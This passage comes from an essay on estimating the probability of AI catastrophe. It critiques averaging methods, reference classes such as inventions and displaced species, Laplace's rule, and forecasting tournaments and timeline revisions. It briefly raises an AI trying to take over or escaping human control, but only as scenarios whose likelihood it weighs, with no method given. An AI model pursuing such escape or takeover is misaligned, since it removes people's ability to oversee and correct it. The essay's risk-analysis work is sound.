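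However, the estimate fell to 1.6% because of how the entrant averaged the 5,000 results. Their ordinary average was 9.6%, but the entrant used the geometric mean of odds, which very low values pull down sharply. To calculate it, one converts each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the root (the square root for two numbers, the cube root for three, and so on) and converts the answer back into a probability.

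Readers objected that the geometric mean of odds is the wrong average for someone who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose you win a prize if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to be one that lands heads 98% of the time or one that lands heads 2% of the time. Your chance of winning is either 49% or 1%, and over many games you would win 25% of the time, which is the ordinary average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. If you used that figure, you would turn down a bet that pays $80 when you win and loses $20 when you don't, even though it would make money on average.

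The entrant's own results contain a simpler reason to reject 1.6% as the overall probability. In 7.6% of the simulated cases, the risk was above 35%, so the overall probability would be at least about 2.7% even if the risk in all the other cases were zero.

The geometric mean of odds has done well in tests as a way of combining several forecasters' answers to the same question. The entrant said that either average could reasonably be defended, and that the distribution mattered more than any single figure. But the ordinary average is the right one for getting a single probability from a set of possible values for the risk, each with its own chance of being the true one.

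Another objection is that the computer mixed different people's answers. If Aida gives each of six steps a probability of 10% and Bjorn gives each 99%, Aida's overall probability is one in a million and Bjorn's is about 94%, which average 47%. If the computer instead picks one of their answers at random for each step, the average result is only 2.6%, because it usually picks some of Aida's. This would be reasonable if Aida and Bjorn disagreed about six unrelated facts. But if they disagree about something general, such as how competent people are, the same person is probably closer to the truth at every step.

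The entrant also calculated the totals with each person's answers kept together, so the same survey gives four different figures.

| Method | Answers mixed between people | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary average | 9.6% | 17.3% |

The survey suggests that a single figure can hide a lot of disagreement about how dangerous AI is. The entrant compares this to buying a house in an area where one bad electrician wired some of the homes. Knowing that the average fire risk is 10% a year would help the owner less than finding out who wired the house, since its true risk might be 1% or 50%. For AI, the entrant thought it would be most useful to find out whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. But the simulated risks combine 42 people's opinions, so the share of them below 3% isn't the probability that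 AI is safe.

The method would also have made survival look unlikely if the survey had started from a list like Soares's. If respondents had given the same answers about six things that must go right, the computer would have produced the same 5,000 numbers, but they would have been chances of survival, and their geometric mean of odds would have implied a 98.4% risk of catastrophe.

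## Base rates and the choice of comparison cases

Alice and Bob disagreed about what happens by default, and people often try to settle that sort of question with a base rate. Forecasters call this taking the outside view, which means estimating from the record of similar cases, whereas taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case at hand. It is hard to decide which cases are similar to AI. Extinction looks very unlikely if AI is one more invention, because no invention has wiped out humanity, but quite likely if building it is more like the arrival of a cleverer species.

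### Why base rates work for homework

The evidence for the outside view comes largely from experiments on everyday tasks, some of which Yudkowsky describes in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). One group of people described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and on average expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, who only estimated when they would finish, expected on average to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline.

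So the students already knew enough to make a good forecast, and they would have done better to rely on that knowledge without further reasoning. Suppose a student planned to finish her last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. She now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. One day early is a much better forecast. Saying that this time will be different doesn't help, since she presumably thought so the other times.

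Yudkowsky compares forecasting a new assignment from earlier ones to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. The new assignment resembles the earlier ones about as much as they resemble each other, and the same habits probably produced them all. There is also direct evidence that thinking about the details makes people's forecasts of such tasks worse.

Neither condition holds for AI. Nobody has built a superintelligence before, and the things people compare it with, such as the printing press and the Neanderthals, have little in common. Nobody has shown, either, that people who think about how AI works forecast its effects less accurately than people who extrapolate from past cases. Yudkowsky later suggested a rule of thumb that if the new case differs from the examples more than they differ from each other, the forecaster is using an analogy, not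 a reference class. An analogy can still be informative, but the homework experiments don't support relying on it alone.

People also use "outside view" to mean trusting experts, extrapolating a trend, or discounting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Each may be sensible, but the experiments on shopping and essays didn't test any of them.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky's essay was part of a dispute on LessWrong about the Singularity, by which he meant an AI improving itself until it was far more intelligent than people. A commenter called taw had argued that readers should dismiss the idea because it belonged with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, "be it good or evil", and such beliefs had a success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson instead compared the Singularity to the rare occasions when economic growth suddenly became much faster. Since that had happened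 several times, he thought it could happen again.

Yudkowsky called this reference class tennis, and showed how easily he could play it too by proposing a class of enormous changes in how complex designs come about. Its two earlier members were the origin of life and the appearance of human designers alongside natural selection. Judging by this class, anyone who expects things to carry on much as before will look "pathetically overconservative".

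Yudkowsky didn't think his own reference class settled the matter either. After the fact, people can compare a rapidly self-improving AI to the origin of life, a faster-growing economy to the invention of farming, or an uneventful outcome to the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel. These comparisons don't help anyone choose a class beforehand. He preferred to reason about causes and make weak, vague predictions.

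Although taw was arguing against people who expected AI to transform the world, the argument passes one part of the symmetry test. It counts against AI utopias as much as AI catastrophes, so an optimist who uses it against Yudkowsky can't then predict universal abundance. The 0% figure is harder to defend. Farming and industry both created what earlier people would have considered a new world, but taw doesn't count them, perhaps because nobody had prophesied them.

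Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the argument and had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's case. He thought inside and outside views were two ends of a continuum and differed in the abstractions, or general categories, they used to describe a case. Outside views tend to use surface features already known to be useful, while inside views use more internal features and longer chains of inference. Hanson thought the key issue was how well grounded the abstractions were. He asked Yudkowsky what details "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, why leaving them out was reasonable, and how well other people had done when they relied on those concepts.

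Yudkowsky said he had no problem with the request put that way, but he didn't see why Hanson should win just because Hanson's categories were closer to the surface. He suggested listing the underlying events without their labels and seeing how much one could infer about AI from them. When he did this, the inference from the invention of agriculture to self-improving AI seemed pretty weak to him.

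Hanson's categories are better grounded, because an economist can measure growth rates in two different eras, while nobody has measured self-improvement in a superintelligence. That doesn't make them relevant, since even a very accurate history of economic growth might be no help in predicting whether an AI would obey its owners.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about whether it is safe to send signals to aliens. Hanson thought the obvious reference class was earlier contacts between societies. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson didn't extend to aliens the trend of such contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, since he used similar reasoning to predict that AIs would trade with people. Hanson may have had a good reason for treating aliens and AIs differently, but if he didn't, this was selective skepticism.

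*You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) argues that because AI can now draft an academic paper or prove a lemma in an afternoon, the historical base rates for what one person can achieve no longer apply. That may well be true, but rejecting a base rate doesn't determine what estimate should replace it.

### Major inventions

People who are relaxed about AI often compare it with printing, steam power, electricity, vaccines, aircraft and so on. None of these wiped out humanity, but it doesn't follow that the next one has no chance of doing so. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for this situation. If an outcome has occurred in s of n cases, the probability that it will occur in the next one is

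(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that every case has the same unknown chance of producing the outcome, and that every value of that chance is equally plausible before anyone looks at the cases. If none of 100 major inventions has caused extinction, the rule gives a chance of 1/102, or about 1%, that the next one will.

There is no agreed list of major inventions, however, and the answer depends on how finely people divide them. With 10 inventions the rule gives about 8%, and with 1,000 it gives about 0.1%. Splitting "electricity" into the telegraph, the light bulb and the electric motor makes AI look safer, much as splitting "study us" made the alien starship look safer.

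The main weakness of using earlier inventions as the comparison class is that AI may be dangerous in a way they were not. Steam engines could not make plans or resist being switched off, and when boilers exploded, engineers could examine the wreckage and build better ones. The record of inventions is a fairly good guide if AI remains a tool that people can correct, but the two sides disagree about whether it will.

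*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues for estimates well below 1%. It points out that scientific and industrial revolutions have always slowed down long before producing anything like superintelligence. It also objects to giving every imaginable disaster at least a 1% chance, because probabilities of outcomes in large systems often approach 0 or 1. For example, the chance of 20 coins all landing heads is less than one in a million.

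The objection to automatic minimum probabilities seems right, but the coin example doesn't show that AI catastrophe is very unlikely. As the essay says, probabilities in large systems can approach 1 as well as 0. A history of diminishing returns is evidence that AI will stop improving before it becomes superintelligent, not that a superintelligence would be safe.

### More capable species

A reader of that essay said that *Homo sapiens* was smarter than the other hominids and exterminated them all, and asked why this didn't count as evidence. Suppose someone lists twelve cases in which a more capable species spread into the territory of a less capable one, and the less capable one died out every time. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 13/14, or about 93%, that humans will die out in the next case, where they are the less capable species.

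Unlike the list of inventions, this class includes a more capable rival with its own aims. The rival doesn't have to be malicious, since a species can die out because another takes its food and land.

But the score of twelve out of twelve oversimplifies the record. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) say only that our lineage probably drove some other hominin species extinct. *Homo habilis* died out long before *Homo sapiens* appeared. Neanderthals may have suffered from a changing climate as well as from competition, and they interbred with our ancestors, so many people alive today carry some of their DNA.

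The worst problem with such a list is that people think of Neanderthals because they died out. Chimpanzees, rats and several thousand other species of mammal have also had to live alongside a much more intelligent species, and most of them still exist, though often in smaller numbers. If the list had 100 mammals on it and 10 had died out, Laplace's rule would put the chance of extinction in the next case at about 11%. Neanderthals could be given more weight because they were closer competitors than rats, but whether that is relevant depends on whether AI would compete with people for the same things. All these cases also differ from AI in that none of the animals designed or trained the more intelligent species.

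### How the weights decide the answer

Someone who sees merit in both comparisons might combine them, giving each a weight according to how likely it is to be the right one. With 90% on inventions and 10% on species, the result is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 93% ≈ 10%

The table shows what happens with other weights.

| Weight on inventions | Weight on species | Combined chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
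| 99% | 1% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 47% |

Nearly all of the 10% comes from the small weight on species. Adding another 100 harmless inventions to the count would lower the combined figure only from 10.2% to 9.7%, while moving ten percentage points of weight from inventions to species would almost double it. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the weights, which express a judgment about whether AI is more like a tool or a rival and aren't derived from counting cases.

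Neither count is a true sample, either. Sampling requires a defined population and a way of drawing from it without looking at the results. Nobody drew the 100 inventions at random from all inventions, and the twelve species would be on the list because they had died out. Laplace's rule also treats the members of a class as interchangeable, so the history of the telephone counts as equally informative about AI and about the telegraph. The result looks precise only because the formula gives an exact answer for any numbers, including 50% when there are no cases at all.

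### Shifts in economic growth

Hanson explained his own choice of reference class in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He estimates that the hunter-gatherer population doubled about every quarter of a million years. After some people took up farming, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, and since the Industrial Revolution the world economy has come to double about every 15 years. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about another 60 times faster with industry.

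Hanson says that after another jump of that size, the economy would take between a week and a month to double, although dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. He thinks only something that affected the whole economy could cause such a jump, and that the best candidate is a machine able to do most human mental work, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. He also notes that the economy doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven times in the farming era, and ten times in the industrial era by the time he wrote, so the next jump is overdue if each era lasts for a similar number of doublings.

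These figures are about how fast things might change, not how many people would die. Neither farming nor industry caused human extinction, but with only two cases, Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance that the next shift will, mostly because of the rule's own assumptions. Farmers also took most of the hunter-gatherers' land, so the survival of the species isn't a very comforting precedent for a group that might be displaced.

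Hanson uses a different comparison to predict that robots probably wouldn't exterminate people. Short people don't conspire to murder tall people, he says, because they trade with them, befriend them and marry them, whereas wars usually break out between separate nations and ethnic groups. He therefore expects robots that are "well-integrated into our economy" to be fairly safe. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on robots being well integrated, and we can't infer that from the history of economic growth.

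The weakest point of Hanson's class is that it has so few members and nobody can say exactly which they are. He suggests two earlier eras, for the growth of animal brains and of the universe, but calls the evidence for them very speculative. A commenter on *The Weak Inside View*, another post from the quarrel between Yudkowsky and Hanson, said that anyone who looked closely could find many more shifts, such as the evolution of multicellular life. The commenter also thought the internet might already be the next one. Hanson says it would be foolish either to ignore the pattern or to be confident that it will continue.

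### Natural extinction

Humanity's own survival provides a much longer record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use it to work out how likely people are to die out from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, including any that nobody has thought of. If the chance of extinction each year is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual extinction rate were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If the rate were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too. The same calculation for the genus *Homo*, which has existed for two million years, gives a probable limit of 1 in 870,000. Over a century, these limits come to about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

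One objection is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from cases that only survivors could have supplied. If humans had died out 150,000 years ago, nobody would be here to do the calculation, so the true risk could be high and our ancestors extremely lucky.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a step to the model. Before anyone can study the past, humans have to survive long enough to develop language, writing or science. When this step happens at a constant rate, the bias is small. It changes the strictest limit by a factor of about 1.2 at most, and the looser ones by a factor of less than 2.

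If the risk of extinction were high, groups that survived long enough to develop science would tend to have short histories. Suppose humans typically died out within 1,000 years and usually needed a million years to develop science. Nearly all of the rare groups that developed it would have done so unusually early, after about 1,000 years, which is much shorter than our own history of at least 200,000 years.

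The argument fails if science could not have come early. If science always took almost exactly 200,000 years to appear, everyone able to ask the question would find 200,000 years of survival behind them, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a rigid timetable is implausible. Artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. They also checked their limits on the risk against other evidence, such as the fossil record of mammals and the frequency of mass extinctions, and found them consistent.

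Survivorship bias may be more serious for the list of inventions. Nobody can compile such a list without writing, mathematics and many other inventions, so anyone who compiles one will find that humanity survived those, however dangerous they were. Later inventions, such as nuclear weapons and genetic engineering, are better evidence. People could already count inventions before these existed, so someone compiling a list today was not bound to find that humanity had survived them. People can also remember a disaster that kills only a tenth of humanity, so the absence of any such disaster caused by an invention is informative too.

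The natural rate has a much bigger weakness as evidence about AI. As Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note, it covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Humanity's survival through 200,000 years of asteroids and volcanoes is therefore no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons or superintelligence. The paper's example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If a nuclear war had a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, the extinction risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the paper's most cautious limit for natural causes.

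### Warnings that came to nothing

Another approach is to count predictions of disaster instead of inventions. Scott Alexander has complained about what he calls the "coffeepocalypse" argument, which says that people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be fine, so AI will be fine too. He usually replies that people have also worried about things that did happen, and asks how anyone knows that AI isn't more like those.

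A single example of a groundless fear proves very little if the speaker went looking for it, because everybody knows that some fears are groundless. The speaker would have to show that false alarms are more common than dangers people worried about too little, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline. Alexander doubts that anyone has shown this. Even coffee isn't a very good example of a false alarm. Kings and queens feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and by Alexander's account coffeehouse organizing did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

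Alexander noticed that he had once liked an argument of the same kind, which people sometimes use to show that superintelligence might be possible. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. This story is also a single example chosen for its outcome.

Ben Landau-Taylor makes a much better case in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He lists popular fears that technology was about to destroy civilization: bombing between the world wars, then radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource exhaustion, pollution, global warming and now AI. He thinks these fears spread in much the same way. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then vividly describe it happening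 within a decade or two, using weaker assumptions. Activists and journalists drop the caveats, and after twenty or thirty years the public loses interest.

On this account, the usual mistake is to infer that something will happen soon because it is possible in principle. Enough radioactive cobalt spread over the whole Earth would kill everyone outside a shelter, but the weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the Earth in this way. The zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that overpopulation would cause mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s, but food is now more abundant than it was then.

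Landau-Taylor argues that the public wants stories about the apocalypse, so the popularity of such a story, even among experts, is not much evidence that it is true. He doesn't conclude from this that AI must be harmless. He says that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and that technology's power to destroy increases over time.

That seems right, but people often conclude too much from it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new technology is catastrophic, and that widespread alarm follows 90% of catastrophic technologies and 60% of harmless ones. Alarm should then raise the probability of catastrophe from 1% to about 1.5%. If alarm were equally common in both cases, the probability would stay at 1%. As with the barometer stuck at "storm", a long history of false alarms is a reason to ignore the next one, but not evidence of safety.

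The failure rate of such warnings is also hard to measure. If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to record it, so a list of such predictions can contain only failures. For lesser disasters, the failure rate depends on how strictly one judges the predictions. In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through air power. War came seven years later and, by Landau-Taylor's estimate, killed about 7% of Europe's population. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilization, but he was right that the war would be terrible and that aircraft would destroy cities.

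Some warnings also fail to come true because people listen to them. Landau-Taylor credits industry with solving the pollution problem, but he notes that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory during the 1970s. Manufacturers also replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. In the years before 2000, programmers spent a great deal of time correcting software that stored years as two digits, and when little went wrong, many people decided there had never been a problem. Prevention doesn't explain every failed warning, since the famines Ehrlich predicted didn't arrive even though many people ignored his advice.

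The success rate of warnings can depend heavily on how one counts those that came to nothing after people acted. Suppose that of 20 warnings, 2 came true, 10 came to nothing although nobody did much, and 8 came to nothing after people took action. The success rate is 10% if the 8 count as false alarms, 17% if one leaves them out, and 50% if they count as correct.

People's memories also affect which warnings end up on the list. Landau-Taylor concentrates on fears that caught on with the public, and mentions others, such as engineered pandemics, only as ideas that stayed niche, so his list is better evidence of public anxieties than of experts' warnings. He also finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War, even when trains and electric light were transforming cities. The nearest thing was a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out. Some Victorian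 doctors thought that rail travel might drive passengers insane, but that was not a fear of apocalypse. So people have not predicted an apocalypse from every new technology. The list has fewer than ten members, all from about a century, and they aren't independent, since Ehrlich helped to organize the campaigns about both overpopulation and nuclear winter.

### Warnings about a growing danger

AI companies keep releasing more powerful models, and the world has not ended. Some people think this discredits those who warned about the earlier models. In another essay, Alexander answers with a story about an experimental drug. A doctor warns that 100 milligrams might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 and 500 milligrams, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

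Alexander concludes that when something will happen eventually, saying that it might happen now isn't a failed prediction. This is largely correct, though the safe doses should make the doctor somewhat less confident. Suppose the doctor is 90% sure that the drug has a lethal dose below 1,000 milligrams, and thinks it equally likely to be anywhere up to that amount. Once the patient has survived 500 milligrams, the doctor should be only 82% sure. But going from 500 to 1,000 milligrams now has an 82% chance of killing the patient, whereas the first 500 had a 45% chance.

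Enough safe results can refute a warning. Someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days, and thinks each day equally likely, should be only about 50% sure after 990 days without it. To do this calculation, a person has to say beforehand roughly when the danger should appear, or at what level of ability. A warning that gives no such range is flawed, because safe releases can't count against it.

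### Why no method escapes the choice

If the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) is right, people can't avoid the problem of choosing a reference class by just thinking carefully about AI instead. For example, a woman of 50 might smoke and run marathons. The death rate over the next ten years may be different for women of 50, for smokers and for marathon runners, and there may be no records of people who are like her in every respect. Her probability of dying in that time depends on how one classifies her.

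Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a problem for frequentists, who define a probability as how often an outcome occurs in a class of cases. Hájek argues that it also affects versions of the other main theories of probability, including the subjectivist one, on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. Some versions avoid the problem, but he thinks they do so only by leaving it unclear why anyone should use probabilities to decide what to believe or do.

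Arjun Devanesan, a philosopher at King's College London, applies this to medicine. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors treat probabilities as credences about individual patients. Devanesan replies that doctors must still decide which facts should constrain those credences, which brings back the reference class problem.

Detailed arguments about AI also depend on comparison cases. When Carlsmith gave 65% to the premise that some AIs would seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage, he needed some idea of what tends to happen in comparable situations. When Yudkowsky reasons about causes, he compares AI training with evolution, and Barnett and colleagues reply that it is more like a child's upbringing. This is reference class tennis again, on a smaller question. Breaking the problem up can still help, because there is often better evidence about the parts. Researchers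 can't run an experiment on whether humanity survives, but they can run experiments on what training does to an AI's goals.

The problem is also easier to manage when people have many predictions to make. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can then efficiently minimize it, although they can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can find out whether smoking or marathon running better predicts how long people live. The first superintelligence is a single case, and if the outcome is extinction, nobody will be able to learn from it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and deny that any suitable reference class exists.

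### Choosing comparison cases fairly

Even so, some comparisons are better than others, depending mostly on whether the same mechanism is at work. People who cite the Neanderthals should say what killed them and whether AI could do the same to us. If their answer is competition for land and game, they need a reason to expect AIs to want the resources people depend on and to be able to take them. People who cite electricity should explain what kept it safe. If their answer is that engineers could learn from accidents, they need a reason to think engineers could still do so after the first serious accident with a superintelligence.

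It also helps to choose the reference class before knowing how its cases turned out. In the old LessWrong discussions, someone defended long-range base rates by pointing out that recessions always look like the end of capitalism, and that fears of running out of coal or food had never stopped the economy from growing. Yudkowsky responded with nuclear weapons, the moon landing and the internet, which surprised people who expected things to stay the same. Both sides chose their examples already knowing how they had turned out. A fairer method would be to write down a rule for choosing cases, such as "every technology that a leading scientific body warned could kill a million people", along with what counts as a warning coming true and how to treat disasters that people prevented. Someone with no stake in the argument could then compile the list.

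Finally, people should report several classes together, with the conditions under which each is a good guide to AI.

| Comparison | Estimate | When it is a good guide to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 major inventions | 1% | AI remains a tool, and people can recover from its failures |
| 12 displaced species | 93% | AI pursues its own aims, needs what people need, and escapes control |
| 2 shifts in economic growth | 25%, from too few cases to mean much | AI changes the economy as much as farming or industry did |
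| Natural extinction | Below 0.7% per century | AI adds no danger that our ancestors did not face |
| Past warnings of doom | No reliable figure | People are warning about AI for the same reasons as before |

Written this way, the estimates don't contradict each other, because each depends on a different assumption about AI. Someone who puts 90% of the weight on inventions should be able to explain why AI will remain a tool, and someone who puts 90% on species should be able to explain why the people who build and train AI would lose control of it.

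## Track records and testable predictions

Enough forecasts about AI have now come due that one can check how predictable its progress has been, and whether the most accurate forecasters of that progress agree about the danger.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and announced the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

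The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups had months and an incentive to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds by much.

The organizers hoped short-term accuracy might show whose long-term estimates to trust. When they published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what AI later achieved.

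| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. They also both overestimated green technology, where the experts made the bigger errors. The experts expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so quoting only the AI results or only the carbon figures can give a misleading picture of how they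 compare.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This is weak evidence against AI transforming anything, because "no change" scored well partly due to the choice of questions. Many asked about things that change slowly or about unlikely events, which did not happen. A rule that never predicts a catastrophe will be right until the first one occurs. On the AI questions, predicting no change would have done very badly.

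The Forecasting Research Institute then compared people's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. So neither the superforecasters' mistakes about AI benchmarks nor their good general record shows whether 0.38% is right or too low. Thirty-eight short-term questions can't settle this, partly because it is hard to measure anyone's skill at predicting very rare events. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

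### Eleven skeptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more time, in a study called "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". It summarized the study in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, and a version later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had eleven experts, whom the organizers found through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31.

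At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, since each group could summarize the other's case well.

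They agreed about more than one might expect:

| Question | Skeptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |

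The "very bad outcome" in the second row includes extinction, a major fall in population, or very low well-being, so it is much broader than an existential catastrophe. Even so, people who give AI a 30% chance of eventually causing a very bad outcome are not complacent about it. They expected the bad outcomes to be spread over a millennium, while the concerned group expected most of them this century. The groups also disagreed about how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

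These disagreements stemmed from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics doubted were very useful for forecasting.

A reader of the summary objected to calling this last difference a matter of worldview. The reader wrote that the concerned group may be guilty of special pleading if it trusts long arguments only about AI, but isn't necessarily biased if it trusts them on every subject, whether or not it is right. Nobody has yet run this symmetry test on these participants, though the Forecasting Research Institute listed whether the difference persists in other debates as a question it would like to study. The same test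 applies to the skeptics, who would be inconsistent if they distrusted long arguments for catastrophe but accepted equally long ones for, say, the economic benefits of a tax reform.

Another reader suggested, more charitably, that the concerned side will rely on longer arguments however its members tend to think, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while someone who predicts continuity can point to history. A third replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that it is a bad sign if such an argument can't move a group of good forecasters even to 1% or 2%.

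### Forecasts of AI progress in 2026

The institute now surveys a larger panel about AI every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, expected it in 2050. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The superforecasters' median year was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts', although in 2022 they had predicted slower progress on AI benchmarks than the experts had.

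The panel also predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, publishes these measurements. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by December, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

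The AI Futures Project has made much bolder forecasts, and it grades them publicly. In 2025 it published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates programming and then reaches superintelligence, all during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported that progress on what they could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

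The group's expected dates have moved in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) introduced a model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said their dates had become only slightly earlier, but they felt somewhat more confident in them.

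Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From those figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. All of them now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, even the one who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

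A model that assigns a 4% probability to something that then happens has probably left something out, and Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about what. How surprising the result is also depends on an uncertain measurement. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and a figure near 1.3 would leave much less to explain.

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts are for different milestones, but the dates are too far apart for the definitions to explain the whole gap. If forecasters' repeated revisions to their timelines are a reason to dismiss the earlier date, the later date is open to the same objection, because the panel behind it has also been revising its expectations, mostly upwards.

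### What mistakes about speed say about danger

People who worry about AI often treat each underestimate of its progress as a point in their favor. Let a be the probability that someone builds powerful AI by 2100, and d the probability of an existential catastrophe by then if they do. Ignoring any danger from weaker systems, the overall risk is

a × d

In the 2023 study, the skeptics put a at 90% and the risk at 0.12%, which makes d about 0.13%. The concerned group put a at 88% and the risk at 20%, which makes d about 23%. These figures are rough because medians from different questions need not fit together exactly. If the skeptics became certain that powerful AI was coming, their risk estimate would rise only to 0.13%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about d, and a high score on a mathematics test is little evidence about d.

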